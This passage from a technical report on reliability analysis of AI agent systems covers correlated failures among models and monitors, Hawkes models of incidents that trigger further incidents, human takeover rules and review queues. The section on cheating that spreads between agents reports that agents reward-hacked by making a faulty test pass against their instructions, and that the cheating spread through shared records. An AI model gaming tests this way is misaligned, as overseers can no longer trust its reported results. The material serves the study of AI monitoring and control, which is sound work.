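| Gaussian | 1 in 31 | 1 in 770 | 1 in 18,400 |
| Gumbel | 1 in 22 | 1 in 240 | 1 in 2,400 |

For moderately bad days, the Gumbel copula gives a chance of both losses occurring together that is only 1.4 times the Gaussian one. For the worst day in a thousand, the chance is more than seven times as high, which means a double disaster every seven years instead of every fifty. As the threshold for "extreme" rises, the chance that one loss is extreme, given that the other is, falls towards zero in the Gaussian copula but levels off at about 41 per cent in this Gumbel copula.

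A year of the shop's records contains only about four days from the worst 1 per cent for each kind of loss, too few to show whether the two losses tend to be extreme together. Knowing how the system works can help. If one model runs both agents, a single fault could make both losses extreme together, and the Gaussian copula would then probably understate that risk. Perrier mentions the Gumbel, the Clayton and the t-copula (a relative of the Gaussian that does allow joint extremes) as alternatives but uses the Gaussian in the simulation.

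### How often AI models fail on the same cases

The most direct test of whether copies of a model fail together comes from Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*. They gave pairs of agents 18,000 retail and finance tasks, such as applying a refund policy or checking a transaction against a limit, and ordinary code scored the results. In 6,000 of the tasks, both agents ran on the same model, Mistral Small. The first agent failed 39 per cent of these tasks and the second failed 37 per cent. Both failed on 36 per cent, compared with the roughly 15 per cent expected if their failures were independent. Of the tasks that at least one agent failed, both failed 90 per cent.

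In this experiment, the first agent handed its work to the second, so the second may have repeated some of the first's errors. But the overlap for copies of one model was still above 80 per cent in two further arrangements where the agents never saw each other's work. Fitting a beta-factor model to the main result gives a β of more than 90 per cent, compared with 10 per cent in the example of the three monitors. The agents were small models and the tasks were hard for them, so the figure may not apply to a monitor that misses one case in 100.

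Different models also share many errors. On the test Kim and colleagues used, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent by chance. In a larger collection of 349 models, the figure was 42 per cent, against 13 per cent by chance. More accurate models agreed on more of their errors, even after the researchers controlled for a common developer or architecture.

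Evidence closer to monitoring comes from AI judges, which are models that grade other models' answers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independence predicts fewer than one. When they agreed unanimously, they were wrong 9 per cent of the time. Kohli summarises the overlap as an effective number of votes,

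n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. With n = 9 and ρ = 0.39, the panel is worth about 2.2 independent judges, and at that correlation even an unlimited number would be worth only 2.6.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found a stronger overlap in errors among newer models. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose the better of two answers in 91 to 93 per cent of cases, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. The researchers warn that the effective number of votes measures lost information and doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be.

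Some of the overlap comes from the questions. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) identified 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models tested got wrong, in some cases because the official answer was wrong. Ambiguous or difficult instructions can also mislead models that have nothing else in common. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers each write the same missile-defence program. In the new experiment, AI coding agents wrote 48 working versions, using various models and three programming languages. Two or more versions failed together on 429 of a million test inputs, compared with 115 expected if the versions failed independently. Many had made the same geometrical mistake, drawing a circle through three points when the task called for the smallest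 circle containing them.

### Certifying a system without assuming independence

An analyst might fit a Gaussian copula to measured failures and use it to calculate the whole system's reliability. Bhardwaj and colleagues show how this can go wrong without warning. They constructed two hypothetical three-component systems. In both, each component succeeds 60 per cent of the time and any two succeed together 46.5 per cent of the time. All three succeed together 39 per cent of the time in the first system, as the Gaussian copula predicts, but only 33 per cent in the second. The chance that all three fail is 20 per cent in the first and 27 per cent in the second.

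The researchers then simulated tests of the second system and used the fitted copula to calculate a lower limit on its reliability. The limit should have been correct in 95 per cent of trials, but it was correct in 36 per cent of trials with 250 tasks and 1 per cent of trials with 2,000, because more data narrowed the estimate around the wrong value. The researchers had picked the worst system that matched the figures for pairs, so the errors will usually be smaller, but it is impossible to tell from data on pairs whether a system is the worst case or a milder one.

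An estimate that assumes nothing about how components' failures are related is safe but often useless. Four components that each succeed 75 per cent of the time might never all succeed at once, so the guaranteed minimum probability that they all succeed is zero. Bhardwaj and colleagues propose measuring how often groups of components succeed together and using these frequencies as constraints. Four components have sixteen possible patterns of success and failure. A computer finds the lowest probability that all four succeed, across every assignment of probabilities to those patterns that fits the measurements within their margins of error.

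In a test on 717 tasks, four copies of one model all succeeded on 53 per cent of the tasks. The success frequencies for single copies and pairs guaranteed only that all four would succeed on at least 25 per cent, and adding the frequencies for groups of three raised this guarantee to 41 per cent. The guarantee holds only for the tested models and mix of tasks, and it requires the tasks to be independent of one another. An analyst could use the same search to find the highest probability that redundant monitors all miss the same case. The monitors would have to examine the same cases, so the analyst could not combine separate test reports to get the result.

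### What different models buy, and what they cost

Using different models makes agents less likely to fail together. In the experiment by Bhardwaj and colleagues, when both agents ran on the same model, the odds that the second failed were 784 times higher if the first had failed. When the second ran on a different model from another company, they were about 107 times higher, so the failures were still far from independent.

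Switching companies matters less than switching models. A smaller model from the same company gave a ratio of about 131, and the difference between that and 107 could be due to chance. Hossain and colleagues found that errors correlated about as much between leading models from different providers (0.42) as among Google's Gemini models (0.40). In Kohli's panel, the three most similar pairs all came from different families. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online products, is the one clear exception, with a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families.

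In software, the remaining correlation reduces the benefit of redundancy. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models write programs for 224 problems and combined the results by majority vote. Using five versions raised the share of fully correct results from 88 to 91 per cent, which was 44 per cent of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all the versions came from one model, voting achieved less than 30 per cent of that gain.

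Ron and colleagues are more optimistic. In their experiment, voting among three versions cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million inputs. But more than half of the single versions had no failures and one had over 10,000, so voting mainly protected against choosing a bad version.

A team that can identify its best model may do better using it alone than taking a majority vote. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 per cent of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5 per cent correctly. The program that counts the votes can also fail. Tunctürk and colleagues calculate that a 5 per cent failure rate in that program would largely cancel the advantage of a vote among three models over the middle one.

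However, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 per cent of the legal questions. A majority vote loses most of that knowledge, but monitors can be set up so that any one of them can raise an alarm. A weak monitor then can't overrule a strong one, and a monitor's difference from the others matters more than its accuracy.

Hossain and colleagues' figures give an idea of how much more. They found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of smaller open models. Adding the small models to a panel of six leading ones doubled its effective number of votes, from 1.9 to 3.8, though its majority verdict was less accurate than that of GPT, Claude and Grok alone (91.5 against 93.3 per cent). Suppose the shop's monitor misses 5 per cent of wrongful deletions and the shop adds a second one. If the two miss rates are p₁ and p₂ and their errors have correlation ρ,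 then

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If the first monitor misses 5 per cent of the deletions, adding a second with the same miss rate would leave 2.9 per cent undetected when the correlation between their misses is 0.56. Adding one that misses 20 per cent would leave only 1.6 per cent undetected when the correlation is 0.07. These correlations come from judging answers, so the shop would have to measure the correlation between its own monitors before relying on these figures.

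Letting any one monitor raise an alarm produces more false alarms. If the weaker monitor wrongly flags 2 per cent of the shop's 30,000 monthly tasks, the reviewers have another 600 harmless alerts to open each month.

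## Incidents that trigger further incidents

Triggering means that one incident raises the chance of later incidents. The deleted table and the double refunds on the shop's bad Tuesday were unrelated, but the first could have led to the second. Suppose the engineers restore the orders table from a midnight backup, which lacks the refunds paid since then. The refund agent reads the table, finds customers who still seem to be waiting for their money, and pays them again, even though its instructions and reasoning are correct.

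Incidents that share a cause call for different repairs than incidents that trigger others. If a faulty model update breaks both an agent and its monitor, repairing the agent leaves the monitor broken. But if a deletion triggers a second round of refunds, preventing the deletion also prevents those refunds. The incident log looks much the same in both cases.

### A rate that rises after each incident

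The standard model of triggering is the Hawkes process, which the statistician Alan Hawkes published in 1971. It starts from the constant rate of the Poisson model and adds a contribution from every past incident. Each contribution is largest straight after its incident and then fades. At time t, the rate is

λ(t) = μ + Σ nβ e^(−β(t − tᵢ)),

where μ is the baseline rate, the sum runs over the times tᵢ of all earlier incidents, and β determines how fast the contributions fade. The remaining number, n, is the branching ratio, the average number of further incidents that one incident directly triggers. (One incident's contribution, added up over all future time, comes to exactly n.) If n is zero, the formula gives the Poisson model again.

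Suppose the shop has a baseline of 0.1 incidents a day, n is 0.5, and β is 1 per day. An incident on Monday morning lifts the rate from 0.1 to 0.6 a day. By Tuesday morning the rate has fallen to 0.28. A second incident then lifts it to 0.78. If no more incidents follow, the rate is back near 0.1 a week later.

This shop still averages six incidents a month in the long run. But after an incident that follows a quiet spell, the chance of another within 24 hours is 34 per cent, nearly twice the 18 per cent that the Poisson model gives.

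### How large the clusters get

Every incident that arises from the baseline can start a cluster. On average it directly triggers n more incidents. Each of those triggers another n, which makes n² in the next generation, and so on. The mean size of the whole cluster, including its first incident, is

S = 1 + n + n² + n³ + ...

Multiplying both sides by n gives n + n² + n³ + ... on the right, which is S without its leading 1. So nS = S − 1, and therefore

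S = 1 / (1 − n).

| Branching ratio n | Mean cluster size | Clusters with a single incident | Clusters of ten or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 82% | 1 in 32,000 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 61% | 1 in 73 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 41% | 1 in 5 |

Even at n = 0.9, two clusters in five stop at the first incident, so a team that has seen only a handful of incidents could easily conclude that its incidents don't trigger one another.

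At n = 1, each incident triggers one more on average. Every cluster still dies out eventually, but a few grow so large that the mean cluster size is infinite. When n is above 1, some clusters never end. At n = 1.2, the share is 31 per cent. In practice, growth stops when the engineers switch the agents off or nothing is left that can fail, and the formula no longer applies.

When n is close to 1, a small error in n causes a large error in the mean cluster size. If n is 0.95 instead of 0.9, the mean cluster has twenty incidents instead of ten.

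The overall rate of incidents is μ / (1 − n), so the same average can come from weak or strong triggering. The shop's six incidents a month could be six separate events, three clusters with a mean size of two, or one cluster of about ten every seven weeks. The best remedy depends on how much triggering there is. With n = 0.5, halving the baseline rate cuts the total from six incidents a month to three, while halving n only cuts it to four. With n = 0.9, halving the baseline rate also gives three, but halving n gives about one. A shop with strong triggering should therefore spend its money on containing incidents, even if this doesn't make the first one rarer.

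All this assumes that n is constant, but n can rise when the people who would contain a new incident are busy with an earlier one.

### Several types of incident

Incidents of one type often trigger incidents of another type. A Hawkes model for several types has a separate rate for each, and every past incident contributes to each rate. The model has a branching ratio for every pair of types instead of a single ratio. The shop's branching ratios might look like this.

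| One incident of this type | Database faults it directly triggers | Refund faults it directly triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Database fault | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Refund fault | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Let D be the mean size of a cluster that starts with a database fault, counting both types, and R the mean size of one that starts with a refund fault. By the same reasoning as before,

D = 1 + 0.2D + 0.6R
R = 1 + 0.1D + 0.3R.

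The solution is D = 2.6 and R = 1.8. Preventing a database fault therefore avoids more incidents for the shop than preventing a refund fault.

The threshold now depends on the whole table. The number of incidents eventually changes by a constant factor from one generation to the next, and this factor is the table's largest eigenvalue. Clusters stay finite as long as it is below 1, and here it is 0.5. Checking each type separately is not enough, because the types can trigger each other. Suppose neither type triggers itself, but a database fault triggers two refund faults on average and a refund fault triggers 0.6 database faults. The number of database faults then grows by a factor of 1.2 every two generations, and the cluster can grow without limit.

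If database faults trigger refund faults but refund faults trigger nothing, a runaway cluster is impossible however many refund faults each database fault causes.

### Errors that pass through a self-driving car

Reliability engineers have applied this one-way version to the perception systems of self-driving cars. In these systems, a camera takes an image, detection software looks for objects in it, and other software then locates them. Raindrops on the lens can distort the image, and the detection software may then miss a pedestrian.

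Public data are rarely enough to trace such a chain, because they cover either single components or the whole car. Fenglian Pan, Zhang and colleagues therefore used a driving simulator in *Quantifying Error Propagation in Multi-Stage Perception System of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022). They first ran it without faults to measure how often the software missed objects. Then they distorted, damaged or added noise to the images, and fitted a Hawkes model in which each camera error triggers a certain number of missed objects on average.

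They used the first nine units of time to predict the number of misses in the tenth, and repeated this thirty times. The Hawkes model's average error was smaller than a Poisson model's by 15 per cent for distorted images, 54 per cent for noisy ones and 34 per cent for damaged ones. Damaged images triggered the most misses.

That model allowed only one component per stage. *Reliability modeling for perception systems in autonomous vehicles* (2024) extended the approach to cars that combine several sensors. In the latest version, *A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation* (Fenglian Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one detector works on camera images, another works on laser scans, and a later stage combines the two to locate objects. The rate of location errors is a constant plus a fading contribution from every error in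 either detector.

The researchers made the detectors fail with probabilities taken from studies of bad weather. In fog, for example, each failed with probability 0.6. In four scenarios (clear weather, snow, rain and fog), conditions stayed the same for the whole 200 seconds. In three more, snow, rain or fog came and went, and the researchers injected errors only between 50 and 100 seconds and from 150 seconds to the end. The task was to predict the number of errors in the last 20 seconds from the first 180. The comparison models were a constant-rate Poisson model and two Poisson models whose rate changes smoothly over time, none of which represents triggering.

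All the models did about equally well in steady weather, but the triggering model was clearly better in changing weather. The constant-rate model used its average rate over the first 180 seconds, only 80 of which had bad weather, so its rate was far too low for the final stretch, which was all bad weather.

The comparison favours the triggering model, which uses the record of detector errors while the other models ignore it. A Poisson model with one rate for good weather and another for bad might have done nearly as well. However, the researchers caused the detector errors themselves, so the direction of influence is not in doubt. The results still come from a simulator, and the researchers name tests on real driving data as the next step.

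They also found that fitting such a model to incident records can underestimate triggering if the records are split into windows that are too short. To save computing time, they split a long record into windows and looked for triggering only within each one. In a test on artificial data, each upstream error triggered 0.3 downstream errors on average. With a suitable window length the estimate was close to this, but with windows a fifth as long it fell to 0.25 and the estimated baseline rate was too high, because incidents triggered by errors in an earlier window were counted as spontaneous. A company that analyses each week's incidents separately would make the same mistake if the incidents' effects last for several days.

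### Do an agent's past errors predict its next one?

A perception system passes its errors forwards, but an AI agent also reads its own earlier output, so its errors can become part of its later input. Rong Pan and colleagues list modelling the clustering in agents' records as a research direction. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) fitted Hawkes models to two collections of such records.

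The first, AgentLogs, contains sessions in which coding agents worked on public software projects. Yan and colleagues distinguish action errors, which are invalid actions, from state errors, which are false statements about the project. In one session, an agent tried to open a script at the wrong location, although an earlier search had shown the right one. Three minutes later, it reported that a piece of setup code was missing, although it had already seen that code.

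The study used 163 sessions from five projects, with 161 errors in total. The later sessions in each project, 78 with 52 errors, were the test set. The study compared a Hawkes model with a Poisson model that took into account the project, the family of AI model and the age of the session, but not the earlier errors.

The second collection covers 950 runs by 12 AI models on ODCV-Bench, a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks with conflicting goals and constraints. Its records have no timestamps, so the researchers measured time in decisions and predicted whether each decision would fail, for instance because the agent called a tool that doesn't exist. Of 9,017 decisions, 270 failed. The researchers made each prediction with a model fitted without data from the same combination of AI model and scenario.

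The score is the logarithm of the likelihood a model assigns to the test data, measured in nats. A gain of one nat means the data are about 2.7 times as likely under the better model.

| Test | Gain from using past errors | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AgentLogs: when errors occur | 10.0 nats | 3.0 to 17.6 |
| AgentLogs: when they occur and of which type | 15.3 nats | 6.1 to 25.2 |
| ODCV-Bench: which decisions fail | 4.2 nats per 1,000 decisions | 1.9 to 7.0 |

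The Hawkes model fits the timing of the 52 errors modestly better than the Poisson model, making each error about 20 per cent more likely on average. The effect of a single failure is easier to see in ODCV-Bench. For a decision with one tool call and an ordinary failure rate of 3 per cent, the fitted coefficients imply a failure rate of about 10 per cent straight after a failure, 7 per cent one decision later and 5 per cent the decision after that. Yan and colleagues caution that these coefficients are not branching ratios, and they don't report a branching ratio for either collection.

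The evidence from AgentLogs is thin. Only eight of the 78 test sessions had more than one error, and only 23 errors followed an earlier one in the same session. One of the five projects showed a small loss. On an earlier, smaller test set of 26 sessions, the gains were positive but their 95 per cent intervals included zero. The researchers chose the larger test set after exploring the same data, and they call the analysis exploratory. The labels are also provisional, and the intervals do not account for this or for how the test set was chosen.

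A better prediction does not prove that errors trigger errors, because a hard task can produce several errors in a row without any of them causing the next. The AgentLogs clock also includes idle time. The 163 sessions last about six days on average, while the Hawkes model's memory fades over one to three minutes. An agent that works in short bursts makes all its errors during those bursts, so they will look clustered even if they are independent.

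ODCV-Bench avoids this problem by counting decisions, and its comparison model accounts for the scenario, so differences in difficulty between scenarios can't explain the gain. But the failures include calls to programs missing from the test environment, so an agent that tries the same missing program three times has three failures with one cause.

Experiments that deliberately insert errors are better evidence of triggering. Yan and colleagues cite one in which false earlier steps in a model's context made its later steps less accurate, although the effect disappeared in versions that reasoned before answering. They also cite a study of groups of agents in which false statements faded as they passed from one agent to the next. The branching ratio therefore probably varies a lot between systems, so a company can't use a ratio measured on another company's agents.

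### When a human should take over

If recent errors make further errors more likely, a supervisor could use them as a signal to step in. Yan and colleagues worked out when this pays in a simulated project. At any moment, either an AI agent works alone, or a human directs the work with the AI's help and decides how carefully to check it. State errors directly reduce the quality of the project, and action errors make the AI's later suggestions worse. The rate of each type of error is

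baseline + (1 − checking effort) × contribution of past errors,

with effort between 0 and 1. Complete checking thus stops all triggering but leaves the baseline errors. The human costs more than the AI, every handover costs a fee, and the final score also subtracts a penalty for instability. The supervisor controls the urgency of a handover and not its exact time, so the model doesn't cover emergency stops.

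A learning program called Hawkes-PPO was trained on this simulation using fading tallies of past errors, but not the true error rates. The researchers compared it with the same program without the tallies, with an approximately optimal policy that has full information about the simulation, and with never handing over. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Policy | Starting with the AI | Starting with the human |
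|---|---|---|
| Approximate best policy | −93.3 | −94.2 |
| Learning program with error history | −93.6 | −94.7 |
| Learning program without it | −95.0 | −97.2 |
| No handovers | −98.1 | −96.0 |

When the human started, the program without error history did worse than a human who never delegated, and the program with error history did better. But error history made two other learning methods slightly worse, so its benefit depends on how the program learns.

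The researchers then varied the strength of triggering. In runs that began with the AI in charge, the human was in charge for 1 per cent of the time with triggering at half its normal strength, 46 per cent at normal strength and 74 per cent at one and a half times normal strength. Because the human stepped in more, this threefold increase in triggering strength came with a fall in the average number of errors, from 5.6 to 5.1 per run. A supervisor who sees fewer errors therefore can't conclude that each error has become less likely to trigger others.

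The fixed cost of human work mattered just as much. When it rose from 25 per cent below normal to 25 per cent above, the human's share of the time fell from 76 to 14 per cent, and the chance of a burst (at least three errors within one unit of time) rose from 37 to 57 per cent. The policy allowed those bursts because preventing them would have cost more than the bursts themselves.

These results follow from the simulation's assumptions, above all that checking weakens triggering. Yan and colleagues chose the strength of this effect rather than measuring it on real supervisors. They also assumed that the supervisor learns of every error immediately. They expect that with delays, errors could pile up before anyone takes over, and they leave this case for later work.

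This is the normal case for the shop. In the AgentLogs model, the slowest-fading part of the memory has lost 96 per cent of its strength after ten minutes. The researchers fixed these time scales in advance, but if they are roughly right, a reviewer who opens an alert after half an hour is too late to stop the direct effects of the error that triggered it. An automatic rule that pauses the agent after two errors in quick succession would suit such a short memory better than a delayed review.

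### Cheating that spreads between agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides the clearest evidence of triggering between AI agents. It reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the tests and told agents to report a task they couldn't complete. An agent that made the faulty test pass anyway was cheating, and each cheat counts as an incident because the instructions forbade it.

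Most of the experiments used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. It cheated 7 per cent of the time when working alone. In teams where agents could read one another's previous work, 94 per cent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4 per cent of those that had seen only honest work.

Agents in the same team might cheat for the same reasons, so Vaid also planted cheats in the record and compared agents that differed only in what they saw. One accepted cheat raised the share of agents that cheated from 44 to 96 per cent for GPT-5.6 Luna, from 9 to 86 per cent for GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 58 per cent for GPT-5.6 Terra. Three accepted cheats raised it to 100, 94 and 68 per cent respectively. For each model, the first cheat raised the share by more than the next two combined. A Hawkes process doesn't fit this pattern well, because in it the third incident adds as much to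 the rate as the first.

An incident can trigger others even after it is caught. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but the cheats stayed in the record with their labels, and a third of the agents that then read the record also cheated. A monitor can therefore catch every incident and still leave the branching ratio, the average number of further incidents that each incident triggers, above zero.

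To test how far cheating spreads, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours without labels. In each network, one planted agent cheated in every round and 64 others were planted to always submit honest code. The share of cheaters among the remaining 191 agents rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others.

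At least 15 agents must have started cheating on their own, because 11 per cent of 191 is about 21 agents and the planted cheater had only six neighbours. A further experiment suggests that seeing honest teammates fail prompted them. When agents saw six honest teammates fail the faulty test, 14 per cent of them cheated, and none did when the record was empty. In a Hawkes model, cheating that started independently would belong to the baseline. Cheating also varied with the programming problem. On one of the two problems used in the networks, no agent cheated in more than 3,000 submissions.

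Vaid doesn't report a branching ratio, but one of the experiments allows a rough calculation. Agents saw the unlabelled work of six teammates, one of whom had cheated, and 61 of 80 cheated too. When an honest teammate had posted a warning that named the faulty test and the rule, 12 of 80 did. After two warnings, only two did. Suppose that six agents read every cheat and that they would otherwise have followed the rule. Then each cheat directly triggers

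- 6 × 61/80 ≈ 4.6 further cheats without a warning,
- 6 × 12/80 = 0.9 with one warning,
- 6 × 2/80 = 0.15 with two.

One warning is just enough to bring the branching ratio below 1. If ten agents read every cheat, the ratio would still be 1.5 after one warning, and the cheating would spread. The ratio therefore depends on how many agents share a record as well as on the model that runs them.

These figures are probably too high for a whole network, because cheaters often share neighbours and an agent can only start cheating once. In Vaid's networks, the number of cheaters grew by a factor of about 1.4 per round. Warnings from the honest agents held the share of cheaters to 12 per cent after three rounds, instead of 30 per cent.

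Warnings worked less well once the system had accepted the cheat. In that case, 82 per cent of agents still cheated after a warning, compared with 20 per cent when the cheat had no label. A note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced cheating from 96 to 68 per cent. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it has passed hidden tests, and making sure warnings reach the team before then.

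The choice of model made the largest difference. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, so its branching ratio in this setting was zero. But Vaid tested only one Anthropic model, and cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

It is also unclear how long the effect lasts. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 per cent of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39 and 32 per cent. Restarting agents after an incident may therefore remove most of the effect, if the cheat is no longer in the record they read. Vaid has not yet tested whether deleting rejected cheats from that record stops the spread.

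## Human review as a queue with limited capacity

Extra monitors and earlier handovers catch more failures, but they also give people more work. Suppose the shop sends its agents' riskier actions, such as large refunds, to three reviewers. Each takes 15 minutes a case on average, so together they can handle 12 cases an hour. Utilisation is the arriving workload divided by this response capacity. If 10 cases arrive each hour, utilisation is 83 per cent, and the team seems to have time to spare.

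### Waiting times near full capacity

Cases wait even when the team keeps up on average, because several sometimes arrive close together and a few take far longer than 15 minutes. The standard formula for the wait is Erlang-C, named after the Danish mathematician Agner Krarup Erlang, who studied telephone exchanges in the early twentieth century. Let λ be the number of cases arriving per hour, μ the number one reviewer can finish per hour, and c the number of reviewers. Then a = λ/μ is the average number of reviewers at work, and the utilisation is ρ = a/c. The probability that a new case has to wait is

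P(wait) = B / (1 + a + a²/2! + ... + aᶜ⁻¹/(c − 1)! + B), where B = aᶜ / (c! × (1 − ρ)),

and the mean wait before a reviewer starts on the case is

W = P(wait) / (cμ − λ).

At 10 cases an hour, a is 2.5 and B is 15.625. The other terms add up to 1 + 2.5 + 3.125 = 6.625, so the chance of waiting is 15.625 / 22.25, or 70 per cent. Dividing that chance by the spare capacity of two cases an hour gives an average wait of 0.35 hours, or 21 minutes.

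| Cases per hour | Utilisation | Chance of waiting | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 24% | 2 minutes |
| 8 | 67% | 44% | 7 minutes |
| 10 | 83% | 70% | 21 minutes |
| 11 | 92% | 85% | 51 minutes |
| 11.5 | 96% | 92% | 111 minutes |

Increasing arrivals from 10 to 11.5 cases an hour adds 15 per cent to the work but makes the wait five times as long, because spare capacity falls from 2 cases an hour to 0.5. At 12 or more cases an hour, the backlog grows without limit. A fourth reviewer would cut the wait at 11.5 cases an hour from 111 minutes to 6.

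Erlang-C assumes that cases arrive independently at a constant rate. When incidents share a cause or trigger one another, waits are longer than the formula predicts. The 111-minute wait is also a long-run average. Cases would wait less if the team started each morning with an empty queue, because the backlog behind that average takes days to build up. The formula also leaves out review quality, so a careless approval counts as a finished case.

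### When review comes too late

A long wait for human review does no harm if someone can still undo the action afterwards. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026), a proposed framework for controlling AI agents while they run, gives each type of action a reversibility window, the time within which it can be undone without the cost growing. Under this framework, review is ineffective if the expected wait is longer than the window, however careful the reviewers are.

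Suppose the shop's agent pays refunds before a person reviews them, and the bank can cancel a payment within 30 minutes. The mean wait passes Besanson's test at 10 cases an hour, when it is 21 minutes, but fails at 11, when it is 51 minutes. The mean is a lenient measure, though, because about a quarter of cases wait longer than 30 minutes even at 10 an hour. The shop would do better to compare the 30-minute window with its longest waits.

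Besanson requires the system to deny an action when no reviewer can deal with it within the window. In the paper's main example, a company's purchasing agent needs a manager's approval for any order of €50,000 or more. The order is on hold in the meantime, so there is nothing to undo, and the window is a ten-minute deadline. If no decision arrives by then, the agent may not place the order. Letting the order through instead would remove human control whenever the managers were overloaded.

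The example has two managers who take six minutes a case. In a simulation, their utilisation was 42 per cent, at which Erlang-C gives a mean wait of only 77 seconds before a manager starts on a case. The decision takes further time, and if handling times vary as much as Erlang-C assumes, roughly one case in four or five would still be undecided after ten minutes. A company that introduced default denial as an emergency measure could therefore find itself using it every day.

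A company can avoid some denials by hiring reviewers or by banning the riskiest actions outright. Besanson also suggests escalating earlier, but warns that stricter escalation rules send more cases to the queue, so this helps only if starting earlier saves more time than the longer queue adds. Another suggestion is to tell the agent the rules in advance, so that it proposes fewer actions that need review. Halving the shop's 11.5 cases an hour would cut the wait to two minutes, which is shorter than the wait with a fourth reviewer.

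### What denial by default costs

Let p be the probability that an unreviewed action is harmful, H the cost of allowing a harmful action and D the cost of denying a valid one. Denial is cheaper than approval if

p × H > (1 − p) × D.

Besanson gives an example in which allowing a harmful action has a loss of H = 100 and denying a harmless one has a loss of D = 1. Denial then has the lower expected loss for any action with more than about a 1 per cent chance of being harmful. Because a human review has a loss of 5 in the same example, and a wrongful denial only 1, no action would be worth reviewing.

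Human review is worthwhile when wrongly approving an action and wrongly denying one both cause large losses. Suppose that denying a valid action causes a loss of 50 instead of 1, and that one action in ten is harmful. The average loss per action is 10 if everything is approved, 45 if everything is denied, and 5 if everything is reviewed by someone who is always right. Denying by default when reviewers run out of time is therefore the worst of the three options, so default denial can cause the largest losses on the actions that most need a person's judgement.

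Denying many of the shop's refunds does little harm, because a customer who doesn't get the money at noon can get it at five. But suppose a security agent asks to lock an account that a thief is emptying. Denying the request lets the theft continue, whereas a mistaken lock is easy to lift. For each type of action, the shop should choose the default whose mistakes are easier to reverse. It should also consider whether anyone might exploit that default. If unreviewed payments went through, an attacker could get a payment approved by flooding the team with requests.

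### Which cases to review first

The reviewers can also change the order in which they take cases. Suppose a fifth of the shop's cases are urgent because their windows are short, and the reviewers always take those next. The mean wait for an urgent case is

W(urgent) = P(wait) / (cμ × (1 − ρᵤ)),

where ρᵤ is the utilisation that the urgent cases alone would produce. At 11.5 cases an hour this comes to six minutes, and the other cases wait 137 minutes on average. The overall mean is still 111 minutes because the reviewers do the same work in a different order. If the shop can reverse the other actions for a day, nearly every review now arrives in time. The benefit shrinks if the shop calls too many cases urgent. With 80 per cent of cases marked urgent, those cases wait 20 minutes.

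A better order doesn't help if more cases arrive than the team can handle. Someone then has to decide which cases no person will see. Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, derive a rule for a system in which an AI model either decides a task itself or sends it to a person. Every task has a risk score between 0 and 1. The system should send a task to a person when

expected cost of an AI error ≥ cost of a review + cost of the extra delay for other cases.

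The cost of delay grows with the backlog, so a task needs a higher risk score to be sent for review when reviewers are busy. If the model's reliability drifts, meaning that it makes more errors at the same risk score, the expected cost of AI error grows and the required score falls. In the paper's simulation, this expected cost is 50s² for a task with score s in normal conditions and 100s² during drift, and a review costs 2. With no cost of delay, the system should send tasks scoring above 0.20 to a person in normal conditions and above 0.14 during drift. If a backlog adds a delay cost of 6, the thresholds rise to 0.40 and 0.28.

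Drift's effect on the threshold is less certain than the backlog's. A long spell of drift will bring more cases, which is a reason to raise the threshold to save reviewers' time. Wang and Rachev get a lower threshold only by assuming that the higher immediate risk outweighs this.

One paper simulated content moderation with ten tasks arriving each minute and five reviewers who each handle 1.2 a minute. The paper gives the team's capacity as 7.5 tasks a minute, but five times 1.2 is 6. At either rate, the team can't review everything. The model drifted about a fifth of the time.

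| Policy | Average cost | Tasks with the reviewers | Severe error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | 58.4 | 0.2 | 40.9% |
| Adjusts to the backlog | 27.0 | 5.8 | 4.7% |
| Adjusts to the backlog and to drift | 26.1 | 6.1 | 2.5% |

Most of the reduction in total cost came from adjusting to the backlog. Information about drift reduced the total cost by only 4 per cent, although it nearly halved severe errors. The fixed threshold is a weak baseline for comparison, since it left the five reviewers almost idle while many severe errors went through.

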